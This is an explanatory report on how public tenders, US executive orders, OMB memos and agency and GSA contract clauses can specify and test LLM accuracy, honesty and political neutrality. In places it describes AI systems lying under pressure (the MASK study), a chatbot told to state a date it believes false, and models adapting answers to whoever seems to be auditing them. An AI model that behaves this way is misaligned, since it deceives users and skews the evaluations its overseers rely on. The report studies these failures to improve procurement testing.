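# Can public tenders specify and verify how an AI system behaves?

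## What a tender can demand, and what it takes to check it

Public procurement is how governments buy goods and services from outside suppliers. In a competitive tender, a public body publishes what it wants, companies submit bids, and the bid that scores best under rules announced beforehand wins a contract. Governments get much of their artificial intelligence (AI) from outside suppliers. For *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 employees of seven US cities. All seven cities used AI tools they had bought, and five had no capacity to develop their own. Some of the AI systems governments buy are chatbots built on large language models (LLMs), which are trained on large amounts of text and answer prompts in natural language. Buyers increasingly include demands about behaviour in the purchase, such as that answers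 be accurate or truthful, that the system withstand misuse, or that someone test it before release. How much such a demand achieves depends on where in the purchase it appears and whether anybody can check it.

### The steps of a purchase

When a city wants a chatbot to answer residents' questions about heating grants, officials first write a statement of need. It describes the problem: too many calls, too few staff, and residents who miss the grant because they never learned the rules. Officials can also write that they want reliable answers, but this does not bind any supplier. Similarly, a US federal agency buying services may publish a "statement of objectives" and let bidders propose how to meet it. Under Part 37 of the *FAR Overhaul*, the rewritten Federal Acquisition Regulation, that statement does not become part of the contract.

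The specification is the part of the tender that sets out what the system must do or how well it must do it. A bidder who cannot meet a mandatory requirement can lose the contract for that reason alone, so a requirement has force, provided someone can tell whether a bid meets it. US agencies must buy services through contracts that pay for results wherever practicable. For these contracts, Part 37 requires a description of the outcome rather than of "how" the supplier achieves it, with measurable standards "to the maximum extent practicable". Under the older, firmer wording in *Subpart 37.6*, such contracts "shall include" measurable standards and a method of assessing performance against them. An official who finds accuracy hard to measure now has a ground for leaving out an accuracy figure. The rewrite of the regulation began as class deviations, which are authorised departures that agencies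 can use before formal rulemaking. That rulemaking opened in June 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* (2026).

Buyers then compare bids on award criteria, the published grounds for scoring them. One procurement specialist showed Johnson and colleagues her city's scoring screen for a past IT purchase. Ten evaluators each gave every bidder 1 to 15 points under headings such as the project plan and the qualifications of the team, then met to pick three finalists for a live demonstration. If a demand about behaviour is an award criterion, meeting it only earns points, so a bidder with a mediocre chatbot and a good price can still win.

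A buyer would do well to try a product before believing the claims in a bid. OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), a memo from the White House budget office, requires federal agencies to test what bidders offer "to the greatest extent practicable". But the cities in the interviews had to sign contracts before they could use systems behind a supplier's paywall. Once harms came to light, three employees regretted the terms they had negotiated.

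The contract makes the supplier's claims binding. A clause about the system's behaviour has most force as a material term, one important enough that breaching it can justify withholding payment or ending the contract. An audit right helps the buyer find breaches by letting it, or someone it appoints, inspect the supplier's compliance. In practice, both sides often start from templates their own lawyers wrote, which can produce odd terms. One city that was struggling to reach its supplier discovered that its contract allowed only five support calls.

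The system must pass an acceptance test on delivery before the buyer accepts or pays for it. The buyer has the most leverage at this point because it hasn't yet paid the supplier. Abbasi, Mikkonen and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements*, recommend trying the system on realistic scenarios with the people who will use it. Their sample clause requires that staff can override every AI recommendation and that the system logs both the recommendation and the final decision. A tester could probably confirm that in an afternoon, but finding out whether the recommendations are any good takes longer. It can also be hard to say when an AI system has been delivered. Federal officials told GAO, the US Congress's audit office, that they acquire AI as a service, with the vendor providing outputs on an ongoing basis (*Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions*,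 2026). An acceptance test at the start of such a service doesn't cover the outputs that the vendor provides later.

The buyer therefore needs to monitor the system over time. The UK Government's *Guidelines for AI procurement* (2020) call for "lifespan testing, not a one-time decision", and the OMB memo requires contract terms that let an agency evaluate the system regularly, for instance every quarter. If monitoring reveals a failure, the buyer needs a remedy: a duty on the supplier to correct the fault, a cut in payment, a return to an earlier version, or termination of the contract.

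Many purchases skip most of these steps. City employees can buy a cheap subscription with a purchasing card or join a contract that another government has negotiated, and the city usually accepts the existing terms. GAO describes cases where companies brought capabilities to federal agencies that had set no specific AI requirement. Such purchases may have no specification in which the agency could state a demand.

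### Outcomes, processes and documents

A tender can set three kinds of requirement for an AI system. An outcome requirement covers what the system does, for example that no more than 2 in 100 of a chatbot's answers about grant eligibility are wrong. A process requirement covers what the supplier does, such as having testers deliberately try to make the chatbot fail or misbehave before each release (red-teaming). A document requirement covers what the supplier hands over, such as a system card, the developer's published account of a model's training, tests, risks and limits.

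Process and document requirements are popular because they are easier to check than requirements on how the system behaves. A clerk can check that a system card has arrived. To check that red-teaming took place, the buyer can read a dated report or settle for an attestation, which is a signed statement from the supplier without the evidence itself. To check the error rate, the buyer needs test questions, agreed right answers, access to the system and someone competent to grade the results.

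But a supplier can satisfy these clauses with a bad system. If the red team finds that the chatbot invents grant rules, the supplier can release it anyway and still comply, because the clause only required red-teaming. Similarly, a system card can meet the requirement even if the results it reports are dismal.

A vendor can complete a disclosure form while saying little about how well its AI system performs. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examined 39 completed copies of a form that the GovAI Coalition, a group of US state and local governments, asks AI vendors to fill in. The form has 23 open questions, including how the vendor measures performance and what the current performance is. In 21 of the 39 forms, the vendor gave no performance results, though 18 of those 21 mentioned a metric. Vendors that did give numbers wrote things like "90% response accuracy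 based on internal testing", without describing the questions asked. No vendor reported a result on a publicly available dataset. The coalition's own review mainly checked whether the form was complete.

The forms were voluntary, and most vendors expected competitors to be able to read them, so the study is weaker evidence about documents that a contract requires a supplier to provide in confidence. A contract can also require the document to state the test set, metric, score and version tested. Kuehnert and colleagues think the form is useful for starting a conversation with a vendor but not for judging a product. A better defence of process requirements is that some failures are ones nobody has yet thought to count, and a duty to look for them may be the most a buyer can get. Such a duty fits poorly with the American preference for specifying the result and letting the supplier decide how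 to achieve it.

### Accuracy, robustness and honesty

An evaluation here means running a system on chosen inputs and judging the outputs by a stated rule. A benchmark is an evaluation whose items and scoring rule are fixed, so that the same test can be run on different models. Accuracy is how well a system's outputs agree with the facts. Robustness is how well a system maintains its performance when inputs are unusual, faulty or hostile, such as a question full of spelling mistakes or a message designed to make the chatbot drop its instructions. Red-teaming is one way to probe robustness, but it produces a list of failures, which is a poor substitute for a failure rate. If testers find ten faults in a week, the city still doesn't know how often residents will encounter them, and testers may find no faults simply because they lack skill.

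Honesty is harder to check. A system is honest if it does not assert what its own information indicates is false, and does not hide what it knows or did. Suppose the heating grant closes on 31 March, but an outdated page in the chatbot's reference material gives 30 April. A chatbot that answers "30 April" is honest but wrong. Now suppose the city has instructed the chatbot to get people to apply early, and it answers "31 March" although all its information indicates 30 April. That answer is dishonest, and accurate only by luck. A grader using an answer key would fail the first chatbot and pass the second.

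*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measures accuracy and honesty separately. For each factual proposition, it puts a model under pressure to state something false, for example by having it draft a press statement for someone with an interest in the falsehood. It also asks the model about the same fact several times in neutral terms, and treats the answers as the model's belief if they agree with one another. The model is accurate when its belief matches the true answer. It lies when its statement under pressure differs from its belief, in a setting where the statement is meant to convince someone. Across 27 models, all from early 2025 or before, accuracy rose steeply with the computing power used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty tended to fall (−0.60). The scores are now out of date, but the distinction still applies, and a buyer has no grounds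 for treating a high accuracy score as a sign of honesty.

A city could in principle run such a test itself, because the method needs only questions and answers, not access to the model's internals. But the test catches false statements and misses omissions, and its automatic grading agreed with the researchers' hand grading in 86.4% of 150 examples, which is respectable for research but weak evidence in a dispute about money. It is also unclear what "belief" means here. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls honesty "operationally undefined" where researchers lack insight into what, if anything, a model assesses to be true. *MASK* treats consistent neutral answers as the model's assessment, which is a reasonable working definition, but a supplier's lawyer could contest it. *Truthful AI* (2021) concluded that the honesty of an arbitrary AI system seems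 very difficult to evaluate.

So buyers will usually check a clause that demands "truthful" output by testing accuracy, with a list of questions and an answer key. AI developers have made the same substitution, even with far more access than any buyer has. Ren and colleagues found that many benchmarks presented as measures of honesty measure accuracy instead. This may matter little for a grants chatbot, because residents mostly need the right date. It matters more for a system that carries out work and then reports on what it did, because the buyer wants to know whether the report is candid, and an answer key for general facts can't show that.

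### Why ordinary software habits fail

A tester can work through a payroll program's finite list of functions, but a chatbot accepts any sentence a resident can type. The city can therefore test only a sample, and a pass is an estimate of how the system will do on questions nobody tried. An LLM may also answer the same question differently on two occasions, so one correct reply doesn't show that it will always answer that question correctly.

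City IT reviews were not designed to check how an AI system behaves. Johnson and colleagues found that reviewers looked at security, ease of use and compatibility, and typically assumed that software would do its job if it had been "programmed correctly". When one city bought a chatbot, the risk of inaccurate answers was "not part of the conversation" with the vendor.

The product may also change after the contract is signed. Suppliers replace or update models, and the version that passed the acceptance test may be gone within months. Abbasi and colleagues propose that contracts include an approval process for model updates and guarantees of stable behaviour for critical functions. OMB's memo goes part of the way. It "encourages" agencies to require that a new version meet performance standards before the supplier deploys it, or that the supplier roll back to the previous version if the new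 one falls short. This is weaker than the memo's requirement on regular evaluation, which contracts "must" allow.

The company that signs the contract often did not make the model. Many of the vendors in the GovAI study built on models from other developers and could not answer questions about training data or model internals, even when they were willing to. A buyer can ask for a flow-down clause, which requires the main contractor to impose the same terms on its subcontractors. But a large developer may not accept terms that reach it through a small reseller with one city as its customer.

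### Four questions for any clause

A clause about AI behaviour is only as good as the answers to these:

1. Is the behaviour defined so that two readers would agree on whether a breach has occurred?
2. Is there a measure, with a threshold that separates a pass from a failure?
3. Who tests which version of the system, and with what access?
4. What follows from a failure?

If a tender requires that the chatbot "shall be accurate", two readers would soon disagree about what counts as a breach. Suppose a resident asks whether she qualifies for the heating grant, and the chatbot replies that people on her income usually do, but leaves out an exception that rules her out. The readers could disagree about whether this is a breach, because the reply is true but misleads her. They could also disagree about a refusal to answer, or about an answer based on a rule that changed the night before.

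The sentence also sets no measure or threshold. Taken literally, it forbids any error, so an LLM chatbot with real users would breach it almost at once. A more generous reading requires only something like reasonable accuracy, which a vendor that scored 90% on an internal test will say it has delivered.

The sentence doesn't specify who tests, so in practice the supplier will, on a version and a set of questions it chooses. The OMB memo sets a much better default for federal agencies. In an independent evaluation, the agency must use data it has defined itself, which should resemble the data in real use and be inaccessible to the vendor. If the vendor does the testing, the agency must require results detailed enough for others to verify or reproduce, where practicable. Many agencies lack the staff for this. In Nextgov's *Agencies are missing a step to share information on better AI acquisition*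 (2026), a news report on the GAO review, officials describe struggling to get data scientists even to evaluate proposals. Some help may come from NIST, the US standards institute, whose AI testing centre is to work with the government's central purchasing agency on methods for evaluating AI in agencies' actual workflows.

The sentence specifies no consequences for a breach. The city would have to rely on general contract law and prove that the supplier breached a standard nobody wrote down, when the supplier holds most of the evidence. The city would more likely complain, ask for a fix, and wait for the contract to expire.

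## The 2025 US memo requiring truthful and neutral language models

The US federal government has put a demand much like "shall be accurate" into its rules for buying LLMs. On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, which limits federal agencies to LLMs "developed in accordance with" two principles. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), gave the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) 120 days to write instructions for agencies. OMB issued them three weeks late, on 11 December, in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memo known as M-26-04.

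Under the first principle, truth-seeking, LLMs "shall be truthful" when users ask for facts or analysis. They must also prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second principle, ideological neutrality, requires LLMs to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not manipulate responses in favour of "ideological dogmas". Developers must not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's outputs unless the user prompts for those judgments or can readily see them.

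The order refers to "dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion) and describes the incidents behind it, including a model that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings when users requested images. The memo omits "such as DEI", so an agency that copies the memo's wording into a contract prohibits ideological dogmas without giving an example of one.

M-26-04 covers any LLM an agency buys, however the agency uses it. It exempts national security systems, although it encourages agencies to apply the principles there where practicable. It also exempts models under free open-source licences and AI that a contractor uses incidentally for its own administration. For image generators, agencies need only draw on the guidance "where practicable". The law firm Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025) described this as notable because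 the order's own complaints included images. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procurement policies. The memo expires on 11 December 2027 unless the budget director extends it.

### Four documents and an optional list

An agency buying an LLM must obtain enough information from the vendor to determine whether the model complies with the principles. At a minimum, it must request:

1. an acceptable use policy, in which the developer separates appropriate from inappropriate uses;
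2. model, system or data cards, which often include benchmark scores;
3. resources for users, such as tutorials and developer guides;
4. a channel through which users can report outputs that violate the principles, for which a general inbox is enough.

None of these is a test that the agency sets. The cards come closest, but the developer chooses the benchmarks, runs them and decides what to publish. The memo sets no passing score, and a card need not include any results about politics. Crowell & Moring point out that many developers already publish at least some of this information, so a large developer can probably meet much of the minimum requirement with documents it wrote for other customers.

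Evaluations appear in a second list of "enhanced" items, which an agency may request if its planned use calls for them. The list includes red-teaming for bias, the vendor's own bias evaluations (for instance with pairs of prompts on political topics), and benchmark scores for "bias, helpfulness, honesty, or accuracy". It also includes system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a user's message, and any changes a reseller has made to the model. The memo doesn't define honesty or name a benchmark for it. Ren and colleagues found that many benchmarks presented as honesty tests measure accuracy, so a vendor could answer a request for an honesty score with an accuracy score, and the agency might not notice.

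The order deliberately kept the requirements light, telling the budget office to "avoid over-prescription" and to let vendors meet the transparency part of the neutrality principle by disclosing a system prompt, specifications, evaluations or other documents. There is a practical case for this, because agencies often buy through resellers who know little about how the developer trained the model. But *Prompt Governance* (2026) finds an implicit assumption in both the order and the memo that inspecting the language of a prompt is sufficient. Anthropic's experience with its Claude models counts against that assumption. The company's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) reports that its system prompt can make a substantial difference to how even-handed Claude is, but that Claude may still give responses that don't follow it.

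### When a vendor can lose the contract

The memo advises agencies to identify the requirements in the two lists as "material to eligibility and payment", so that they can terminate for default if the vendor "refuses to take corrective action". An agency that follows the memo closely will therefore make the documents material, but may have weaker grounds to terminate over untruthful answers. The order goes further by calling for contract terms that require the LLM itself to comply with the principles, and that charge the vendor for removing the system if the agency terminates after giving the vendor reasonable time to fix the problem.

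A false answer from the model doesn't put the vendor in default. Under the memo, the agency must first identify noncompliance, and it can terminate the contract if the vendor then refuses to act. A vendor that adjusts the model but doesn't fix the problem hasn't clearly refused. Vendors run a greater legal risk if they misdescribe their product. The law firm Crowell & Moring warns of liability under the False Claims Act, which penalises false claims for government money.

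Withholding payment may also achieve little. Federal News Network reported in December 2025 that 43 agencies had signed up to deals negotiated by the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, under which licences for leading models cost a dollar or less. Under such a deal, an agency has almost no payment to withhold, although the vendor may still fear losing a federal customer.

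### The two earlier memos

M-26-04 builds on two OMB memos from April 2025, which agencies have to consult if they want to test a model. M-25-22 covers buying AI and includes rules on product testing and hidden test data. M-25-21 covers how agencies use AI, with particular attention to "high-impact" systems, whose outputs are a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect, for example, people's rights, safety, or access to housing and credit.

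An agency could combine the three memos by taking the truth-seeking principle from M-26-04, writing a hidden set of test questions under M-25-22, and testing most thoroughly where M-25-21 classes the system as high-impact. But M-26-04 doesn't require this, and an agency can meet its minimum requirements without asking the model any questions. José Arrieta, a former federal technology and acquisition official who welcomed the memo, asked in the Federal News Network report how agencies would audit models if they had no explicit audit policy.

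### What the agencies wrote

The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) is the fullest answer among the agency documents. It is a letter to contracting officers dated 8 May, eight weeks after the deadline, and comes with a contract clause that the main contractor must pass down to every subcontractor.

The department's clause softens the budget office's first principle, that an LLM "shall be truthful". It requires the LLM to be "oriented toward" factual and accurate outputs, and the contractor warrants only that it used "reasonably designed processes" to promote them. A contractor could satisfy this by pointing to curated data and sensible benchmarks, even if the system often gave wrong answers. But if the department gives notice of "repeated or systemic" inaccuracies, the contractor must make reasonable corrections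 at no charge, though the clause doesn't specify how many errors count as repeated.

The department's wording on neutrality is better than the budget office's original. It says the system must not "systematically favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint" by default, and a buyer can look for a systematic pattern in a few hundred answers. The budget office's ban on "intentionally" encoding judgments requires evidence of the developer's intent.

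The letter tells contracting officers to include "minimum accuracy and performance thresholds" in their solicitations, but neither the letter nor the clause gives a figure. Omitting one is defensible, because an error rate that is tolerable in a tool for drafting emails could be dangerous in one that summarises reactor documents. But each office must then set its own thresholds, and an office without the necessary expertise may write vague ones.

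The contractor does most of the testing. It must run bias evaluations on "Contractor provided, government approved Government-defined test suites", an unclear phrase that could lead the two sides to disagree about who writes the questions. It must also re-verify compliance every year, but the department sees a summary of the results only if it requests one. The contractor must give notice before material changes to the model, but it doesn't have to repeat the tests first. It must also provide features for logging interactions and monitoring performance, which a determined office could use to run its own tests.

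The clause's strongest terms cover what happens if a contractor fails to comply. The department's acceptance of the work and payment for it depend on compliance. After a written notice and a period to fix the problem, the department can withhold payment, suspend parts of the system, record the failure so that it counts against the contractor in future competitions, or terminate the contract. But the clause excludes the department's management and operating contracts, under which outside organisations run its national laboratories.

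The Department of the Interior's *Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) came out in January, before the deadline. It follows M-26-04 on documents and adds testing similar to M-25-22's. Evaluators should try products "to the maximum extent feasible" while comparing bids, and vendors should roll back a new version that doesn't meet performance standards. It doesn't set a standard for truthfulness or neutrality.

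The Pentagon's guidance is dated 20 October 2026, seven months after the deadline. It makes compliance mandatory and provides three templates that offices can adapt, covering the choice of transparency requirements, the documents vendors must submit, and the wording of the contract (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy was more ambitious, ordering officials to establish "benchmarks for model objectivity as a primary procurement criterion" within 90 days. The R Street Institute's *Tech leader* quotes this order and a critic who called the timeline "unrealistic for such a fundamentally difficult challenge". GSA has also issued its own AI contract terms, as *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reported in October.

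### Testing for truth-seeking

An agency can test parts of the truth-seeking principle quite well. A benefits office could write 300 questions that its rules answer clearly and 100 that they leave open, then count correct answers on the first set and admissions of uncertainty on the second. It would need both sets, because a chatbot that hedges on every question would score well on the open ones but be useless to claimants. The memo's enhanced list includes the basis for this test in its reference to "ambiguous versus straightforward questions".

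*ConsistencyAI* (2025), a benchmark that cites the order, tests whether models give the same facts to people from different demographic groups. It would detect a chatbot that tailors its facts to the person asking, but not one that gives everyone the same wrong answer.

Other parts of the principle are hard to test. It requires models to "prioritize" scientific inquiry and objectivity but doesn't specify over what. Correct answers also don't prove that a model is honest.

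### How developers measure political bias

Two developers published tests of neutrality in the autumn of 2025. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test using about 500 prompts written by the company. They cover 100 topics, with five versions per topic ranging from liberal to conservative, both emotionally charged at the extremes. GPT-5 thinking, one of OpenAI's own models, graded the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying the user's slant, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more than the other, and refusing to engage without a valid reason. Scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is better. The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored up to 0.138 and 0.107 respectively, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Strongly charged liberal prompts led to more biased answers than charged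 conservative ones did.

OpenAI also wrote reference answers to illustrate its standard of objectivity, and even these did not score zero for bias. They would therefore fail a contract requirement of no bias at all on this test. OpenAI also reports that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses show signs of political bias. That figure is of little use to a buyer because, as the company acknowledges, it partly reflects how rarely people ask politically slanted questions.

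Anthropic tested models with pairs of prompts that raised the same contentious topic from opposing sides, such as the Democratic and Republican positions on healthcare. A model that writes three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other gets a low score for even-handedness. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the responses to 1,350 pairs on 150 topics. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%.

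Both companies graded their own products with their own models, but Anthropic checked how much the choice of grader affected the results. GPT-5 agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 92% of the pairs in a subsample, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed 85% of the time. The gap between the graders was widest for Llama 4, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one response seemed helpful and neutral but failed to engage with the request. The models' ranking also depends partly on their settings, because Anthropic ran Claude with its system prompt and GPT-5 without one.

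### Other tests give other answers

Independent tests have produced quite different results from Anthropic's. For *Evaluating political bias in LLMs*, Promptfoo, a company that makes AI-testing software, put 2,500 political questions to four models and scored their answers from 0 (far right) to 1 (far left). Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.718 and Grok 4 scored 0.655, both left of centre, though these two came top of Anthropic's test. Andy Hall reports in *AI's Political Architecture* that he, Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer studied how Americans perceive the answers of models released by late summer 2025. Of the models they studied, Grok was perceived as the most left-wing. Federal agencies have also bought Grok, which is made by Elon Musk's company xAI.

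The *Washington Post* tested six newer models, as Business Today's *Are AI chatbots politically biased* (2026) reported in June. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave the most skewed answers, and Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93% of cases. In *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, a blogger then re-ran the experiment under conditions they considered fairer and more realistic. The large effect disappeared, leaving a slight tendency towards left-leaning answers.

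Such swings occur partly because models adapt to whoever seems to be asking. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave three standard political questionnaires to six leading models and varied only the asker's stated identity. They concluded from 30,990 responses that the usual audits partly measure how a model accommodates the person it infers is testing it. A buyer who gives a model one questionnaire once may therefore learn little about how it will answer different users.

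### Neutral compared with what?

A vendor accused of breaching the neutrality principle could reply that there is no agreed definition of neutral. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) argues that every response to a political topic, including silence, takes some kind of position, and that nobody can fully discern a decision-maker's intent. Anthropic concedes that there is "no agreed-upon definition of political bias". All the results on Promptfoo's scale, for example, depend on where the company put the centre.

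Researchers have looked for better ways to measure neutrality. Chen and Elderson Nosti (2026), in *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, compare models' predicted votes with parties' actual votes. This is verifiable, but it shows which parties a model resembles, and a model in the middle of one country's parliament might be well to one side of another's. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) defines a neutral response as one that people on opposing sides of an issue both approve of, so a refusal that neither side approves of doesn't count as neutral. For *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), senior experts helped write editorial rules with pass/fail examples for each type of prompt. The result is a verdict of "approximate neutrality", and the researchers don't present their definitions as the only or best ones.

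Paired prompts avoid much of the problem. A tester doesn't need to know where the centre lies to see that a model wrote a full essay for one party and refused the other. The test measures consistency, which a buyer can require in a contract without settling any political question. This seems the right answer to a vendor who claims that the whole subject is too vague to test, but it works only for a narrower promise than "neutral". A model may argue both sides equally well on request and still lean one way when asked for a straight answer, which may be part of why Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 did so well on one test and looked left-wing on another.

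The two principles can also conflict. Anthropic's graders look for similar "strength of evidence" in both responses. If the evidence on a disputed claim about crime or tax favours one side, a truthful model should give that side the stronger case, and it may score worse on the paired test for doing so. The Energy Department's ban on disfavouring "any" viewpoint has the same defect. An agency could reduce the conflict by using paired tests only for questions of value and checking answers to questions of fact against an answer key, though people will disagree about which questions are factual.

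With those limits, an agency could write a testable clause requiring the delivered system to treat at least 90% of several hundred pairs even-handedly. The clause could also name the grader and require human review of disputed cases and a retest at each update. The 90% threshold would be somewhat arbitrary. If each of Anthropic's 1,350 pairs counts as a pass or fail, sampling error alone is about 1.7 percentage points either way, so GPT-5's 89% can't be distinguished from 90%. The agency should also write its own pairs and keep them secret, because Anthropic has published its set and a developer could train a model to do well on it.

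The agency would have to run the test on the product it bought. Anthropic tested Claude with the system prompt from its consumer website. Customers who connect their own software to the model don't have to follow the same standards of even-handedness and can configure Claude to reflect their own values. An agency that buys this kind of access therefore can't assume that the published scores of 94% and 95% apply to its system.

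## The US General Services Administration's AI clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) has written a contract clause, 552.239-7001 of its acquisition regulation (GSAR), that lets the government test an LLM in the form an agency uses. The clause could affect many agencies because they order software through government-wide contracts that GSA runs. GSA published two drafts in 2026 before settling on a final text. All three versions include the right to test, but the final text omits an earlier promise that the model would be truthful.

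### Two drafts and a final text

GSA released the first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), on 6 March. It planned to add the clause to its Multiple Award Schedule, a large set of contracts that agencies can order from on terms GSA has already negotiated. After suppliers asked for more time, GSA extended the comment period to 3 April and dropped the clause from that month's update of the Schedule, as Wiley reported in *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026).

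The March draft covered every kind of AI system and allowed contractors to use only American ones. On 17 June GSA published a second draft, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), with comments due by 3 August. This version applied only where an LLM would process government data, and it exempted LLMs embedded in a "common commercial product" such as a word processor. The Association for Competitive Technology (ACT), which represents small and medium-sized technology companies, warned in *Public Comments of the Association for Competitive Technology* (2026) that ChatGPT might be common enough to be exempt while a specialised health model would not.

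GSA issued the final text at the end of September as a class deviation. Contracting officers could use it immediately, and it became mandatory for new contracts on 19 October. It remains policy until GSA rescinds it or completes a formal rulemaking, which has no date yet. GSA scheduled the clause to be added to the Multiple Award Schedule on 6 November, in an update called Refresh 34, according to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. The clause covers chatbots, agents and other products in which an LLM is a material feature and handles government data. It expressly includes document and productivity tools, but not an LLM that a contractor uses only internally.

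| | March draft | June draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | "Commercial efforts" to ensure a truthful, neutral system | Stricter duty, without the "commercial efforts" qualifier | "Reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity |
| Government tests | The government's own benchmarks, with no duty to disclose them | Same right, but the government must disclose benchmarks it relies on to terminate | Right kept; contractor makes "best efforts" to provide testing tools |
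| Model changes | Notice within 7 days of identifying a harmful change; 30 or 15 days' access to a successor model | Broad definition of "material change" | Same periods as in March, with looser duties if a third party retires the model |
| Documentation | Existing documents on testing, known biases and performance, on request | Exception for trade secrets | Documents on "unbiased AI principles" still due on request |
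| Refusals | None based on a vendor's discretionary policies | Narrower government licence | Clause still overrides conflicting vendor policies |
| Suspension | Until the contractor resolves performance issues | Same | At any time |
| Cost of removing the system after termination | Contractor pays reasonable costs | Contracting officer sets a cap | Cap of 25% of the affected order |

### From a truthful model to a reasonable effort

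The March draft copied the White House's two principles almost word for word, including diversity, equity and inclusion as the example of an ideological dogma. The budget office had left that example out of its memo. The draft would have barred contractors from intentionally embedding partisan judgments in a model, for example through the selection of training data. But they would only have had to make "commercial efforts" to ensure that a system followed the principles. GSA removed that qualifier in June, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*.

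ACT replied that this would put virtually every LLM in breach, because all developers select their training data. This objection is weak, because a developer can select data without intending to embed a partisan judgment. ACT's point about open-weight models is stronger. Their developers publish the numerical weights but not the training data and code, so a small company that builds on such a model cannot prove what the original developer intended. Microsoft, Nvidia and Palantir also objected to the principles, as Will reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (2026).

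In the final text, the contractor must use "reasonable efforts to design, train, and configure the LLM" to answer factual questions and prioritise accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity. This duty no longer includes the word "truthful" or the ban on embedding partisan judgments. Taken literally, the clumsily drafted sentence means that the contractor, not the model, "must acknowledge uncertainty" where reliable information is incomplete. It is also unclear whether reasonable efforts are enough to meet that requirement.

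The title of Will's *‘Hallelujah’* (2026) quotes Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, reacting to the near-disappearance of the "unbiased AI principles". She thought the changes reflected "how unworkable this requirement is both technically and contractually". Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, expected the shorter version to do much less harm, but warned that an official with a political agenda could still use the wording about accuracy and objectivity to pressure a vendor.

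GSA deleted the list of principles from its clause, but a contractor must still hand over documentation and testing methods related to them on request. Agencies also remain bound by the executive order, whatever the clause contains.

The move to an effort standard changes what an agency has to prove. Suppose a grants chatbot gets 12% of eligibility questions wrong. If the contract allows at most 5%, the agency can prove a breach by showing the error rate. If the contract requires only reasonable efforts, the agency has to show that the supplier's work was unreasonable, and the supplier can respond with records of careful data selection and testing. The Energy Department's clause has the same weakness.

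Suppliers have a fair argument for this standard, because nobody can build an LLM that never makes a mistake. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group for software companies, asked GSA to limit the principles to commercially reasonable efforts and to recognise that developers and government customers share responsibility for them. An agency that fills a chatbot's reference library with outdated rules is partly to blame for its wrong answers. But a contract can also allow for mistakes by setting an agreed error rate, and it can exclude errors that come from the agency's own documents.

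### Refusals

The March draft licensed agencies to use an AI system for "any lawful Government purpose". It also barred the system from refusing a request because of the vendor's "discretionary policies". Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* described the effect as overriding vendors' safety policies. The draft did not require vendors to retrain a model or alter its weights, so it was probably aimed mainly at usage rules and the filters around a model, not at refusals the model had learned in training.

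An agency could measure refusals quite easily by sending the system 200 lawful requests and counting how many it declined. It would be much harder to tell whether a filter or the system's training caused each refusal, and the draft clause treated those causes differently.

GSA narrowed the licence in June, and the Professional Services Council, which represents government contractors, welcomed the change (PSC, 2026). The final clause still takes precedence over conflicting vendor policies and terms of service. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic also centred on limits on use.

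### Testing the system that staff use

Under the final text, the government "reserves the right to conduct automated assessments of the LLM". It can assess bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factors it chooses. It runs its own benchmarks on the system as the contractor has deployed and configured it for government users.

To test a benefits chatbot, an agency's staff might write 400 questions and agree on the answers from the agency's rules. A script would send the questions to the same service that claimants use and store the replies. Staff would then grade the replies against the agreed answers, perhaps with a second model doing the first pass, and repeat the test a month later with some new questions.

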